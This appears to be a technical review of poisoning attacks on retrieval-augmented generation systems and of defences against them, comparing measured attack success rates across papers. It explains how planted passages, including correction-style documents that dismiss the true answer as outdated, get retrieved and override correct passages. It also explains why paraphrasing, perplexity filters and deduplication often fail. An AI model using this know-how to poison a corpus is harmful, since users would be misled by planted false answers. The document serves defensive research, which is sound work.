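# Defences against poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation: paraphrasing, added correct knowledge and their measured limits

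## How a poisoned document changes an answer, and where defences intervene

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using documents that the system looks up when a user asks. The documents come from a corpus, such as an encyclopaedia, a company's internal files or a crawl of the web. Developers use RAG because a model's training stops at some date and models sometimes invent facts. With RAG, developers can keep the corpus current, and users can check an answer against its source.

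In retrieval-augmented generation, anyone who can write to the corpus can influence the answers. In knowledge corruption, or corpus poisoning, an attacker plants texts in the corpus so that the system gives an answer the attacker chose. Researchers have proposed many defences, including rephrasing the question, rephrasing the retrieved passages, and adding passages that state the correct answer. How well these work depends on where in the system they act and how many texts the attacker planted. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 concerns an attacker who plants only one text.

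### One question through the system

Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, use to illustrate the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. Before anyone asks it, an encoder (a neural network) has turned every passage in the corpus into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the question arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. The retriever then scores each passage d against the question q:

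s(q, d) = sim(f_Q(q), f_T(d))

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts, and sim is usually the dot product of the two lists or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever ranks the passages by score and returns the top k, most often with k = 5. The system puts those passages and the question into a prompt with a standing instruction. Zou and colleagues instruct the model to give a short answer based on the passages, or to say "I don't know" if the passages don't contain the answer. The generator, which is the language model, then answers "Sam Altman".

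Often, few of the five passages support the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the CorruptRAG attack, examined 50 questions taken from Google searches and found that for most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) made a similar count for its RAG Security Bench and found only one supporting passage for most questions. The other passages are related to the topic but don't answer the question.

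Now suppose someone adds a passage saying that Tim Cook has become OpenAI's chief executive. If its embedding lies close enough to the question's, it takes one of the five places, and the generator reads it alongside four genuine passages. A plain RAG system has no step that checks the claim. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on a defence of that name, states that RAG "trusts retrieved evidence by default".

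### The attacker's position and the two conditions

The attacker in Zou and colleagues can add m texts to the corpus for each target question, but cannot read the corpus, query the generator or see the generator's parameters. The attacker can add these texts by editing a Wikipedia page, publishing a website that a crawler will pick up, or working inside the company that keeps the files. In the "black-box" setting the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, while in the "white-box" setting the attacker has its parameters, as anyone does when a system runs a publicly released retriever.

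For CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues keep the black-box setting but cut the budget to m = 1, which makes it a single-document attack. They also assume the attacker knows the correct answer, arguing that anyone can get it by asking the system beforehand. The attacker can then plant a correction-style document, which names the correct answer and describes it as outdated or mistaken.

In both papers the attacker chooses the target questions in advance, which is a narrower threat than it may sound. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 135 works. Of the 64 attack papers, 31 target questions or records not known beforehand, but only 2 of the 56 defence papers address such attacks.

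A poisoned text must rank among the k retrieved passages (the retrieval condition) and then lead the generator to the target answer, the wrong answer the attacker wants (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues tested these conditions separately by planting five texts per question at k = 5 and leaving out either the part that resembled the question or the part that carried the false claim. Texts made only to resemble the question filled every retrieved place, but the system gave the target answer on just 3% of questions. Texts that carried only the false claim filled about half the places, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. Texts with both parts filled 96% of the places and succeeded on 97% of questions. A defence can therefore work by breaking either condition. *ShieldRAG* (2026), a defence paper, divides the problem in the same way, into which documents the system retrieves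 and how the generator interprets them.

To meet the generation condition, Zou and colleagues design each text to produce the target answer when it is the only passage in the prompt, but in use the prompt contains other passages too. When they fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five retrieved, the attack succeeded on 48% of questions with one poisoned passage and on 100% with five. An attacker with a single text needs a claim strong enough to prevail over four other passages, so the success of a single-document attack depends heavily on the kind of claim the text makes.

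### What the measurements mean

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions on which the system gives the target answer. Accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct one. Three further measures describe retrieval alone. Precision is the share of the k retrieved passages that are poisoned, recall is the share of the m planted texts that the retriever returns, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If r planted texts reach the top k, precision is r/k and recall is r/m, and F1 simplifies to:

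F1 = 2r / (k + m)

When one of five retrieved passages is poisoned, precision is 1/5, recall is 1, and F1 is 2/6, or 0.33. This is the highest F1 a single-document attack can reach at k = 5. On Google-search questions, CorruptRAG has an F1 of 0.33 and a recall of 0.98. Only the recall is informative here, because F1 would be no higher than 0.33 even if the retriever always returned the poisoned text.

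Readers can use the same formula to work out how many texts an experiment planted. At k = 5, the highest possible F1 is 0.57 for two texts, 0.75 for three, 0.89 for four and 1 for five, and it falls again beyond five. The F1 of 0.96 reported for PoisonedRAG is therefore possible only with five planted texts per question. In the RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.95 for one of the two CorruptRAG variants, which also implies five texts, although the attack was built for a single text. The accompanying ASR of 0.88 is therefore for a prompt made up almost entirely of poisoned passages and does not measure the effect of one document.

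ASR can fall without accuracy rising, because the generator can also give some other wrong answer or say that it does not know. When Zhang and colleagues rephrased the questions as a defence against that same CorruptRAG variant, ASR fell from 0.88 to 0.83 but accuracy stayed at 0.04. Full recovery would have raised accuracy to 0.82, its level without any attack. The PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG papers give ASR for their defences but no accuracy, so it is unclear how often a blocked attack led to a correct answer.

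Scoring methods differ as well. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the generated answer contains the target answer as a string. In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues object that a target answer of "no" would then match "I do not know", so they use a language model as the judge instead. For PoisonedRAG on one question set, string matching gave an ASR of 0.58, the model judge 0.69 and human readers 0.73. Two papers may therefore report ASRs that differ by this much because of scoring alone.

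### Where a defence can act

A defender can intervene at six points: the question, the corpus, the ranking, the retrieved passages, the prompt and the combining of answers. Before retrieval, the defender can rephrase the question. In the corpus, the defender can remove suspect texts, such as duplicates or texts with high perplexity (a measure of how improbable a wording is under a language model), or add correct ones. At the ranking, the defender can return more passages or make the retriever harder to fool, and *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents defences at this stage. The defender can then rewrite the retrieved passages or filter them with a method such as TrustRAG, which clusters them and discards those that look inconsistent. InstructRAG adds instructions to the prompt to read the passages sceptically. To combine answers, RobustRAG has the generator respond to separate groups of passages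 and then takes a vote, while AstuteRAG consolidates the passages with the generator's parametric knowledge (what it knows from training).

Nearly all of these defences act after the poison is in place. *DenialRAG* (2026), a paper on single-document attacks, tests five defences and notes that all of them start from an already poisoned corpus. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers on attacks that begin by poisoning the stored knowledge and 4 on defences that mainly protect it.

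Four of the defences have names similar enough that papers run them together:

| Defence | What the defender changes | Condition it is meant to break |
|---|---|---|
| Question paraphrasing | The wording of the user's question, before retrieval | Retrieval |
| Passage paraphrasing | The wording of the k retrieved passages, before the generator reads them | Generation |
| Knowledge expansion | The number of passages retrieved (a larger k) | Generation |
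| Correct knowledge expansion | The corpus, which gains c passages per question stating the correct answer | Generation, and retrieval if the new passages push the poison out of the top k |

Question paraphrasing might turn the example into "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?", in the hope that a poisoned text built around the original wording will no longer rank in the top k. But a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, which is what embeddings encode. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on layered defences, gives this as the reason rewording does not move the question far enough from the poisoned text.

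Zou and colleagues rephrase only the question, and they rule out rephrasing the texts in the corpus because it would take too much computation. Passage paraphrasing avoids this problem by rewriting only the k passages that the retriever returns. By then the poisoned text has already met the retrieval condition. Rewriting can weaken an attack that depends on particular wording, such as an embedded command, but a faithful rewrite of a plain false statement is still false.

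Papers use the label "Paraphrase" for different defences. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, credit the "Paraphrase" defence they test to the PoisonedRAG paper, yet they describe it as rewriting the retrieved passages. In *DenialRAG*, the same label means rewriting the user's question. Readers comparing results for "Paraphrase" therefore have to check which defence each paper tested. *ToxicRAG* (2026), another attack paper, uses the clearer term "query rewriting".

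Any benefit from knowledge expansion comes from diluting the poisoned texts with clean ones. An attacker who plants m texts can fill at most m of the k retrieved places, so any k above m leaves room for at least k − m clean passages. With m = 5 and k = 50, the poisoned texts make up about a tenth of what the generator reads. A larger k cannot break the retrieval condition and makes it easier to meet, since a poisoned text ranked seventh is not retrieved at k = 5 but is at k = 10.

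Zhang and colleagues argue that retrieving more passages to dilute the poison may not help against a single poisoned document, because CorruptRAG has a high success rate even when only one of five passages is poisoned. Under one of the formal bounds in *TriShieldRAG*, a poisoned share of 0.2 is comfortably safe, but the paper concludes that its defences that pool signals across passages do not reliably handle single-document poisoning. A low share of poison is therefore weak evidence of safety when the poisoned passage makes a strong claim.

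In correct knowledge expansion, the defender writes c passages that state the correct answer and adds them to the corpus, so that more of the retrieved context contradicts the poison. Whether this could also keep the poisoned document from being retrieved depends on k, the number of passages retrieved. With c = 5 and k = 5, the new passages could in principle fill every retrieved place, but with c = 5 and k = 10, the setting in the CorruptRAG paper, at least five places stay open. The defence also requires much more of the defender, who must know in advance which questions need protecting and what their answers are.

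The main text of the CorruptRAG paper cites PoisonedRAG for correct knowledge expansion, but the appendix introduces the defence as new and stronger. The appendix is right, because Zou and colleagues tested only a larger k in PoisonedRAG.

### The three question sets

Most of the experiments draw on the same three collections, each a set of questions with its own corpus:

| Question set | Source of the questions | Source of the corpus | Passages in the corpus |
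|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 |
| HotpotQA | Written to require facts from several texts | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 |
| MS-MARCO | Bing searches | Web pages | 8,841,823 |

A large corpus gives less protection than you might expect from these numbers, because a poisoned text competes only with the passages closest to the question it targets.

The number of questions matters more for interpreting the results. Zou and colleagues attack 100 questions from each set, all with short factual answers, and the CorruptRAG paper and the RAG Security Bench also use 100 at a time. Zhao and colleagues reuse the PoisonedRAG questions and target answers. With 100 questions, an attack success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a drop of three or four percentage points, which is a change on only three or four questions, is too small to show that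 a defence works.

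## Rephrasing the question and retrieving more: the PoisonedRAG tests

*PoisonedRAG*, the paper that introduced the first attack, also reported the first measurements of question paraphrasing and knowledge expansion (retrieving more passages). Zou and colleagues posted it in February 2024, and the version they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025 contains the same defence tests. They tested those two defences, perplexity filtering and duplicate removal, and none of the four stopped the attack. Question paraphrasing has still remained a standard test, and *DenialRAG* applied it to single-document attacks in August 2026.

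### Five poisoned texts per question

In the black-box setting, the part of a poisoned text that resembles the question repeats the question's wording. In the white-box setting, the attacker tunes that part to the particular retriever. A language model writes the rest, which carries the false claim. It writes a new version in fluent prose for each text, so the texts for one question make the same claim in different words.

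By default, Zou and colleagues planted m = 5 texts per question and retrieved k = 5 passages, with Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. Without an attack, this system answered 70% of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO. Under the black-box attack, it gave the target answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. Seven other generators, including GPT-4 and several sizes of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, gave the target answer to at least 88% of the questions in every set.

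The attack also had almost no effect on questions the attacker had not targeted. In a test of 1,000 such questions, the retriever returned a poisoned text in 0.3% of cases, and none of the answers changed. An operator who watched only the system's general accuracy would probably not have noticed the attack.

Five texts is a generous budget at k = 5, because together they can fill every retrieved place. These are the full black-box results of the experiment in which Zou and colleagues fixed how many of the five passages were poisoned:

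| Poisoned passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The first poisoned passage accounts for about half of the attack's success, while the fifth adds only 6 to 12 percentage points. A defence that pushes one poisoned passage out of a full set of five is therefore unlikely to lower the attack's success rate by much more than that.

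### Rephrasing the question

Paraphrasing began as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to fulfil harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested it on an attack that adds a string of gibberish to the request. An optimisation program finds the string by trying many combinations of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), and the string works only if it reaches the model mostly intact. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt first, hoping to remove the gibberish but keep the meaning of ordinary requests.

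The defence worked well on two of the three models tested. On Vicuna-7B, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no gibberish. On Guanaco-7B, it fell from 96% to 33%, against 31% with no gibberish. The third model, Alpaca-7B, fulfilled 95% of the requests even without an attack, so there were few refusals for the defence to restore.

Paraphrasing ordinary instructions lowered the quality of the models' answers by 10% to 15% on a standard benchmark. Jain and colleagues also showed that an attacker who has the paraphrasing model's parameters can make it output the gibberish unchanged.

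Jain and colleagues paraphrased the text that contained the attack. In RAG, the defence rewrites the user's question, which contains no attack, and leaves the poisoned texts unchanged. Zou and colleagues expected the defence to carry over because the attacker fits each poisoned text to one phrasing of the question. But rewording the question can only weaken its match with the poisoned texts, which still concern the same thing.

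Paraphrasing the corpus would have been closer to the original defence, but Zou and colleagues ruled it out because it would take too many resources. For Natural Questions, it would have meant rewriting almost 2.7 million passages.

GPT-4 wrote five rephrasings of each target question. The system retrieved five passages for each rephrasing and answered it. The ASR is the share of all rephrased questions that received the target answer. Since m and k are both 5, F1 is the share of retrieved passages that were poisoned.

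| Question set | Attacker's setting | ASR, original question | ASR, rephrased | F1, original question | F1, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Black-box | 97% | 87% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Natural Questions | White-box | 97% | 93% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | Black-box | 99% | 93% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | White-box | 94% | 86% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MS-MARCO | Black-box | 91% | 79% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
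| MS-MARCO | White-box | 90% | 81% | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The drops range from 4 to 12 percentage points. Each figure covers 500 rephrased questions, but these come from only 100 originals, so the smallest drops could easily be due to chance. The larger drops are probably real, but the attacker still succeeds about four times in five.

The F1 column helps to explain why. Rephrasing reduced the average number of black-box poisoned texts among the five retrieved from 4.8 to about 4.2 on Natural Questions, and from about 4.5 to 3.5 on MS-MARCO. It therefore removed at most one poisoned text on average, and the remaining ones were enough for the attack to work. With exactly four poisoned passages, the ASR on Natural Questions was 90%, close to the 87% measured with rephrasing.

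On HotpotQA, rephrasing removed no poisoned texts, possibly because the false claim alone was enough to get them retrieved. When Zou and colleagues tested texts that carried only that claim, the texts still filled 99% of the retrieved places on HotpotQA, compared with 48% on Natural Questions and 36% on MS-MARCO. This may be because a HotpotQA question names several specific things, which a passage that answers it falsely also has to mention. Rephrasing helped retrieval most on MS-MARCO, where the poisoned texts depended most on their resemblance to the question.

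Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted the copied question from each of the original PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions, and their retriever still returned 93% of the texts. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, poisoned texts filled only 48% of the retrieved places. However, Kumar and Sahaym used a different retriever, retrieved ten passages instead of five, and searched a corpus of only 24,295 documents, where fewer genuine passages can compete with a poisoned one. The higher figure may be more relevant to a company that runs RAG over its own files, in which case paraphrasing the question would protect even less than it did in the original tests.

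On HotpotQA, the ASR fell by 6 points in the black-box setting and 8 in the white-box setting, though the retriever returned just as many poisoned texts as before, so something must have changed at the generation stage. Zou and colleagues suspect that a copy of the question inside a passage also makes the generator more likely to rely on that passage, and a rephrased question would no longer match the copy. This explanation fits the white-box texts less well, because they contain no exact copy. Some rephrasings may also have slightly changed the question's meaning.

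Two RAG designs meant to improve accuracy did more against the attack than rephrasing, which gained 10 points. Self-RAG trains a model to decide when to use retrieved passages and to criticise its own answers, and CRAG adds a component that grades the passages for relevance. Black-box ASR was 77% with Self-RAG and 78% with CRAG on Natural Questions, 87% and 76% on HotpotQA, and 73% and 74% on MS-MARCO. The comparison with rephrasing is rough because Self-RAG relies on its own specially trained model.

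### Retrieving fifty passages

Knowledge expansion was the most effective of the four defences. With five poisoned texts, raising the number of retrieved texts (k) from 5 to 50 reduces the poisoned share from 100% to 10%.

At k = 50, the ASR on HotpotQA was 41% for the black-box attack and 43% for the white-box attack, down from 99% and 94% at k = 5. A generator that repeated the claim in a randomly chosen passage from the 50 would give the target answer only about 10% of the time, so the poisoned texts still had roughly four times the influence their number would suggest.

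This is likely because most of the clean passages don't answer the question, and so don't contradict the false claim. If m poisoned texts give the false answer and g clean passages give the correct one, the share that matters is closer to m/(m + g). For example, if three of the 45 clean passages answer the question, the five poisoned texts make up 10% of the passages but five of the eight answers. Raising k helps only as far as it raises g, and each further passage ranks lower, so it is less likely to contain the answer.

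The attacker can also respond by planting more texts. When Zou and colleagues kept k at 50 and increased m, the ASR rose. Ten planted texts bring their share of the retrieved passages back to 20%, and 25 bring it to half. The attacker only has to write each text once, which took between one and three GPT-4 calls on average, while the defender has to process ten times as many passages for every question, including those nobody has attacked.

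### Perplexity and duplicates

The perplexity filter also came from work on jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues found that it caught nearly all the gibberish prompts, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

Each PoisonedRAG text combines a normal question with a false claim written by a language model, so most of it is as predictable as Wikipedia text. Zou and colleagues found that any limit on unpredictability low enough to catch most of the poisoned texts also removed a large fraction of the clean ones. The white-box texts, in which the attacker has altered some of the wording, were only slightly easier to detect.

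PoisonedRAG's description of its perplexity test is incomplete. The paper names cl100k_base, from OpenAI's tiktoken library, as the model used to calculate perplexity. However, cl100k_base is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens without assigning them probabilities, so it cannot produce a perplexity on its own.

The conclusion still holds. Kumar and Sahaym repeated the test on the Natural Questions texts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a threshold meant to remove 1% of clean passages. The filter missed every poisoned text. When they allowed it to remove 5% of clean passages, it still missed 81%. On a medical corpus, where they generated the poisoned texts themselves from a template, the same kind of filter missed only 6%. Perplexity can therefore catch clumsy writing, but an attacker with a good language model can produce fluent text.

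To remove duplicates, Zou and colleagues computed a hash of every text in the corpus (a short code that changes if even one character changes) and deleted texts with the same hash. This did not change ASR or F1 on any of the three question sets, because no two poisoned texts were identical.

A filter for near-duplicates does a little better. The one that Kumar and Sahaym tested missed 68% of the poisoned texts as PoisonedRAG inserts them, and 99% after they deleted the copied question, so it had mostly been detecting the question that all five texts shared. If an attacker plants only one text, neither kind of filter has another planted text to compare it with. *GuardRAG* (2026) still uses retrieval expansion and deduplication as the first steps of a larger defence, and lists as a limitation that the defence may become unreliable when the retriever returns only a few poisoned texts.

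### From five texts to one

All the rephrasing results above come from an attacker who plants five texts per question. Given the same text, question and corpus, a poisoned text planted alone is at least as likely to be retrieved as it would be in a group of five. A text reaches the top five if fewer than five others rank above it, and a lone poisoned text competes only with the clean passages, not with four other poisoned texts as well. Rephrasing could therefore well keep out fewer single texts than the 17% that the F1 of 0.83 on Natural Questions might suggest.

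A single planted text is weaker at the generation step because it shares the prompt with four clean passages. With PaLM 2, it succeeded 44% to 54% of the time (first table, one-passage row). Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, reran the attack with somewhat newer models and found higher rates. With Llama-3-8B as the generator and k = 5, one planted text put the target answer into 60 of 100 responses on HotpotQA and 64 of 100 on Natural Questions. Five planted texts raised those counts to 96 and 92. Mistral-7B was more vulnerable, at 80 and 72 for a single text. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B gave the target answer in 57 HotpotQA responses, close to the 8B model's 60.

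Dahal and Xiong retested the successful five-text attacks with only one poisoned passage at a time. At least one passage reproduced the target answer on its own in all 96 HotpotQA cases and in 91 of the 92 Natural Questions cases, so the attack rarely needs several texts to work together. Additional poisoned texts seem to help mainly by displacing clean passages that would contradict them.

These counts overstate the attack's success. Like Zou and colleagues, Dahal and Xiong first counted a response as a success if it contained the target answer as a string. Under that rule, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA responses from Llama-3-8B counted as successes with no poisoned text in the corpus. They then had a language model judge whether each response endorsed the target answer. With one planted text, the count fell from 60 to 35 on HotpotQA, where the judge could not decide on another 9 responses, and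 from 64 to 42 on Natural Questions. A generator given both a false claim and a true one will sometimes mention the false one only to reject it. The 41% that remained after knowledge expansion on HotpotQA may also be too high for this reason, since the generator had many clean passages to draw on and Zou and colleagues scored by string matching.

A defence can also perform very differently against one poisoned text than against five. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for unusual gaps between the passages' retrieval scores. On HotpotQA it caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one poisoned text and none of the 96 that used five. A single poisoned text tends to score well above the clean passages, but when all five passages are poisoned there is no such gap. Results at m = 5 can therefore either understate or overstate how well a defence works against a single poisoned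 text.

The age of the models also limits what these results show. PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna were several generations old by late 2026, and the open models that Dahal and Xiong used date from 2023 and 2024. Newer generators may be better at weighing one passage against four, or may have more parametric knowledge that helps them reject a false claim, but neither set of experiments can show this.

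An attacker who can plant only one document could also use a stronger text than PoisonedRAG's, which mostly just asserts the target answer. When Zou and colleagues examined the failed attacks, they found that some of the poisoned texts happened to mention the correct answer too, and the generator gave that answer instead. CorruptRAG's correction-style documents mention the correct answer in order to dismiss it.

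## Adding correct passages against one poisoned document: the CorruptRAG tests

One correction-style document works about as well for an attacker as five PoisonedRAG texts. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced CorruptRAG in April 2025, planted a single text per question and got the target answer on 92% to 98% of questions, depending on the question set and the variant of the attack. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded on 69% to 83%. One of the four defences they tested, correct knowledge expansion, almost eliminated PoisonedRAG's success on HotpotQA, but CorruptRAG still succeeded on at least 72% of the questions in every set.

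### Why one text per question

Most earlier attacks assume that the attacker can plant enough texts to outnumber the passages that give the correct answer, which Zhang and colleagues consider unrealistic. If two of the top five passages support the correct answer, the attacker needs three poisoned texts for a majority, so attacking 100 questions takes 300. Each text has to get past whoever controls the corpus. An attacker who needs only one text per question has an easier job and, they argue, is harder to notice.

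Attacks normally succeed less often when fewer texts are planted. In *Anti-Knowledge Corruption*, a conference poster, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report an attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions of 65% with one false text per question, 84% with three and 98% with five, retrieving five passages each time (k = 5). They conclude that earlier attacks succeed mainly because the false passages overwhelm the genuine ones. But 65% is still high for one false text among five, so outnumbering the genuine passages helps the attacker but isn't necessary.

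The claim about stealth is harder to assess. *ToxicRAG* does not assume that operators notice repeated insertions, and treats an attacker who plants one text per question as a separate case worth studying. Planting one text per question also doesn't hide a large campaign if the texts all look alike, as they do in one of the two CorruptRAG variants.

### What a correction-style document claims

For the question about OpenAI's chief executive, a bare false claim would be that Tim Cook runs the company. The generator must then choose between this passage and any that name Sam Altman. An injected instruction would tell the generator to answer "Tim Cook", whatever the evidence. A correction-style document would say that Altman used to run the company and that Cook does now. It contains no instruction for the generator to reject, and it makes the passages that name Altman look outdated, which could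 lead the generator to disregard them.

In CorruptRAG-AS, the attacker uses a fixed template that presents the correct answer as outdated and the target answer as current. In CorruptRAG-AK, a language model rewrites this text, so the phrasing varies from question to question but the claim stays the same. A filter that looks for phrases repeated across the corpus might catch the AS texts, but it would find much less repetition in the AK texts.

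The two variants performed about equally well for Zhang and colleagues, but not in a later test. *ToxicRAG* compares several attacks, each with one text per question and k = 5, on four small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
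| CorruptRAG-AK | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |

AK beat AS in all twelve combinations of model and question set, by 12 to 31 percentage points. In three of the twelve, AS did worse than PoisonedRAG's plain false claim. Labelling the correct answer as outdated therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, and how the text is written seems to matter a lot.

All of these rates are well below the 92% to 98% in the original paper, possibly for several reasons. The *ToxicRAG* corpus for Natural Questions contained only 115 to 127 clean passages, all marked by the dataset's annotators as relevant to one of the target questions. Most questions in the full corpus have less support. The scoring was also stricter, since an attack counted as a success only if the system did not give the target answer without it. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attacks may have been tested on different samples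 of 100 questions. CorruptRAG's success rate depends on the system it attacks, but the retest can't show which of these differences mattered most.

### Five correct passages against one

Few passages in an ordinary corpus state the correct answer to a given question, and correct knowledge expansion is meant to compensate by adding more. For each target question, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write five passages (c = 5) stating the correct answer and added them to the corpus, which also contained the poisoned text. The retriever then returned ten passages (k = 10), and the generator answered as usual. If the retriever found all five new passages and the poisoned one, the other four places went to passages already in the corpus.

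These are the success rates without the defence and with it:

| Attack, one text per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

The paper highlights a fall in PoisonedRAG's success rate to 1%, but only on HotpotQA. On the other two datasets, PoisonedRAG still succeeded on about one question in six or seven.

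Adding correct passages lowered CorruptRAG's success rate by 14 to 24 percentage points. Drops that large are unlikely to be chance, even with only 100 questions per set. But the attacker still got the target answer on roughly three questions in four.

The paper gives no accuracy figures, but accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the ASR. Under CorruptRAG, the defended system answered at most 19% to 28% of the questions correctly, even though the defender had added five correct passages to the corpus for each question. Under PoisonedRAG, the maximum is between 83% and 99%. The true accuracy could be much lower.

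### Why five passages can lose to one

If a generator gave equal weight to every passage that answers the question, then with five correct passages and one poisoned one it would give the target answer about one time in six, or 17%. PoisonedRAG's rates are close to this, at 14% on Natural Questions and 17% on MS-MARCO. CorruptRAG's rates are more than four times as high, so the generator must give its text far more weight than it gives a single correct passage.

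One interpretation is that the poisoned text already accounts for the correct passages by presenting them as outdated. If OpenAI had just changed its chief executive, a corpus would still contain many older passages naming the previous one. Finding five of them is therefore consistent with the correction, and gives a generator that has accepted it little reason to change its answer.

A claim that the other passages are outdated could make their number almost irrelevant. Suppose that a passage naming Altman is r times as likely to turn up if Altman is still chief executive as it is if Cook has replaced him. If the passages are independent, n of them multiply the odds in favour of Altman by r^n. With r = 2, five passages multiply the odds by 32. But if outdated passages naming Altman would still be common after Cook replaced him, r is close to 1. With r = 1.1, five passages multiply the odds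 by only 1.6. This calculation is only an illustration, because language models may not weigh evidence this way, and five passages written by the same model for the same purpose are hardly independent.

If this is right, the problem is hard to fix in the generator. A genuine announcement of a new chief executive would also contradict more numerous older passages. A generator trained to follow the majority of passages would resist CorruptRAG, but it would also reject true updates, and keeping answers current is one of the main reasons to use RAG. The system would need information from outside the text, such as a reliable date or source, to distinguish true updates from poisoned documents.

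The results in *ToxicRAG* give the interpretation some support. Its main attack also presents the target answer as an update, but adds invented events to explain the change and names several authorities that supposedly accept it. This attack had the highest success rate in eleven of the twelve combinations and tied with CorruptRAG-AK in the other. On Natural Questions, it succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions.

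Higher ranking does not explain these differences. On Natural Questions, a poisoned text ranked first for 90% of questions with PoisonedRAG, 85% with CorruptRAG-AS, 74% with CorruptRAG-AK and 47% with ToxicRAG. The success rates ran in the opposite order. These counts include poisoned texts written for other questions, but they provide no evidence that CorruptRAG succeeds more often because its texts rank higher.

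A simpler explanation for the defence results is that CorruptRAG may be a stronger attack from the start, so the same amount of contrary evidence leaves it with a higher success rate. On Natural Questions, CorruptRAG-AS's success rate fell from 97% to 80%, which means the odds in the attacker's favour fell from about 32:1 to 4:1, a factor of eight. PoisonedRAG's fell from 69% to 14%, which took the odds from about 2.2:1 to 0.16:1, a factor of about fourteen. Measured by odds, the correct passages kept much of their effect against CorruptRAG, which started from a much higher success rate.

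On HotpotQA the result was the opposite, with the odds falling by a factor of about 17 for CorruptRAG-AS and almost 500 for PoisonedRAG. A couple of different answers would change the factors in both comparisons considerably, because a rate of 97% means three attacks failed and a rate of 1% means one succeeded.

Varying the number of added passages would help distinguish the two explanations. If the poisoned text makes the model discount the correct passages, going from five to ten should make little difference. If CorruptRAG is simply a stronger attack to begin with, each additional passage should keep weakening it. Another approach, which *DenialRAG* takes in later experiments, is to remove the denial of the correct answer and measure how much weaker the attack becomes.

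### Two changes at once

The comparison is flawed because Zhang and colleagues measured the undefended rates at k = 5 and the defended rates at k = 10. The defended system had five more correct passages in its corpus, but its generator also received twice as many passages.

Retrieving more passages (a larger k) probably matters little for CorruptRAG, whose success rate stayed similar as k rose from 5 to 30 in a separate test by Zhang and colleagues. The added correct passages therefore probably account for most of the 14 to 24 point fall in its success. A plain false claim is more sensitive to k, so some of the fall in PoisonedRAG's success may have come from the larger k.

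Wen and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They propose the same defence under the name "document augmentation" and tested it on Natural Questions against an attacker who planted five false texts per question:

| Passages retrieved (k) | Correct passages added (c) | ASR | Poisoned texts retrieved, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 98% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 83% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 31% | 2.1 |
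| 10 | 5 | 42% | 4.9 |

Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the attack's success rate by 15 points. Adding the correct passages at k = 10 lowered it by another 41 points, so they accounted for most of the benefit. Because the generator still read almost all of the poisoned texts at that setting, the added passages worked by changing the other passages it read.

At k = 5 the added passages also displaced poisoned texts from the retrieved results. The average number of poisoned texts retrieved fell from 4.8 to 2.1. With the correct passages in the corpus, raising k from 5 to 10 made room for almost three more poisoned texts, and the attack success rate rose from 31% to 42%.

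This suggests that Zhang and colleagues may have weakened their defence by choosing k = 10. At k = 5, the five added passages keep a poisoned text out of the retrieved set only if all five rank above it. If every ordering of these six texts were equally likely, the poisoned text would rank last one time in six, so the generator would usually still read it. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues report a test of one poisoned text and five added passages at k = 5, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

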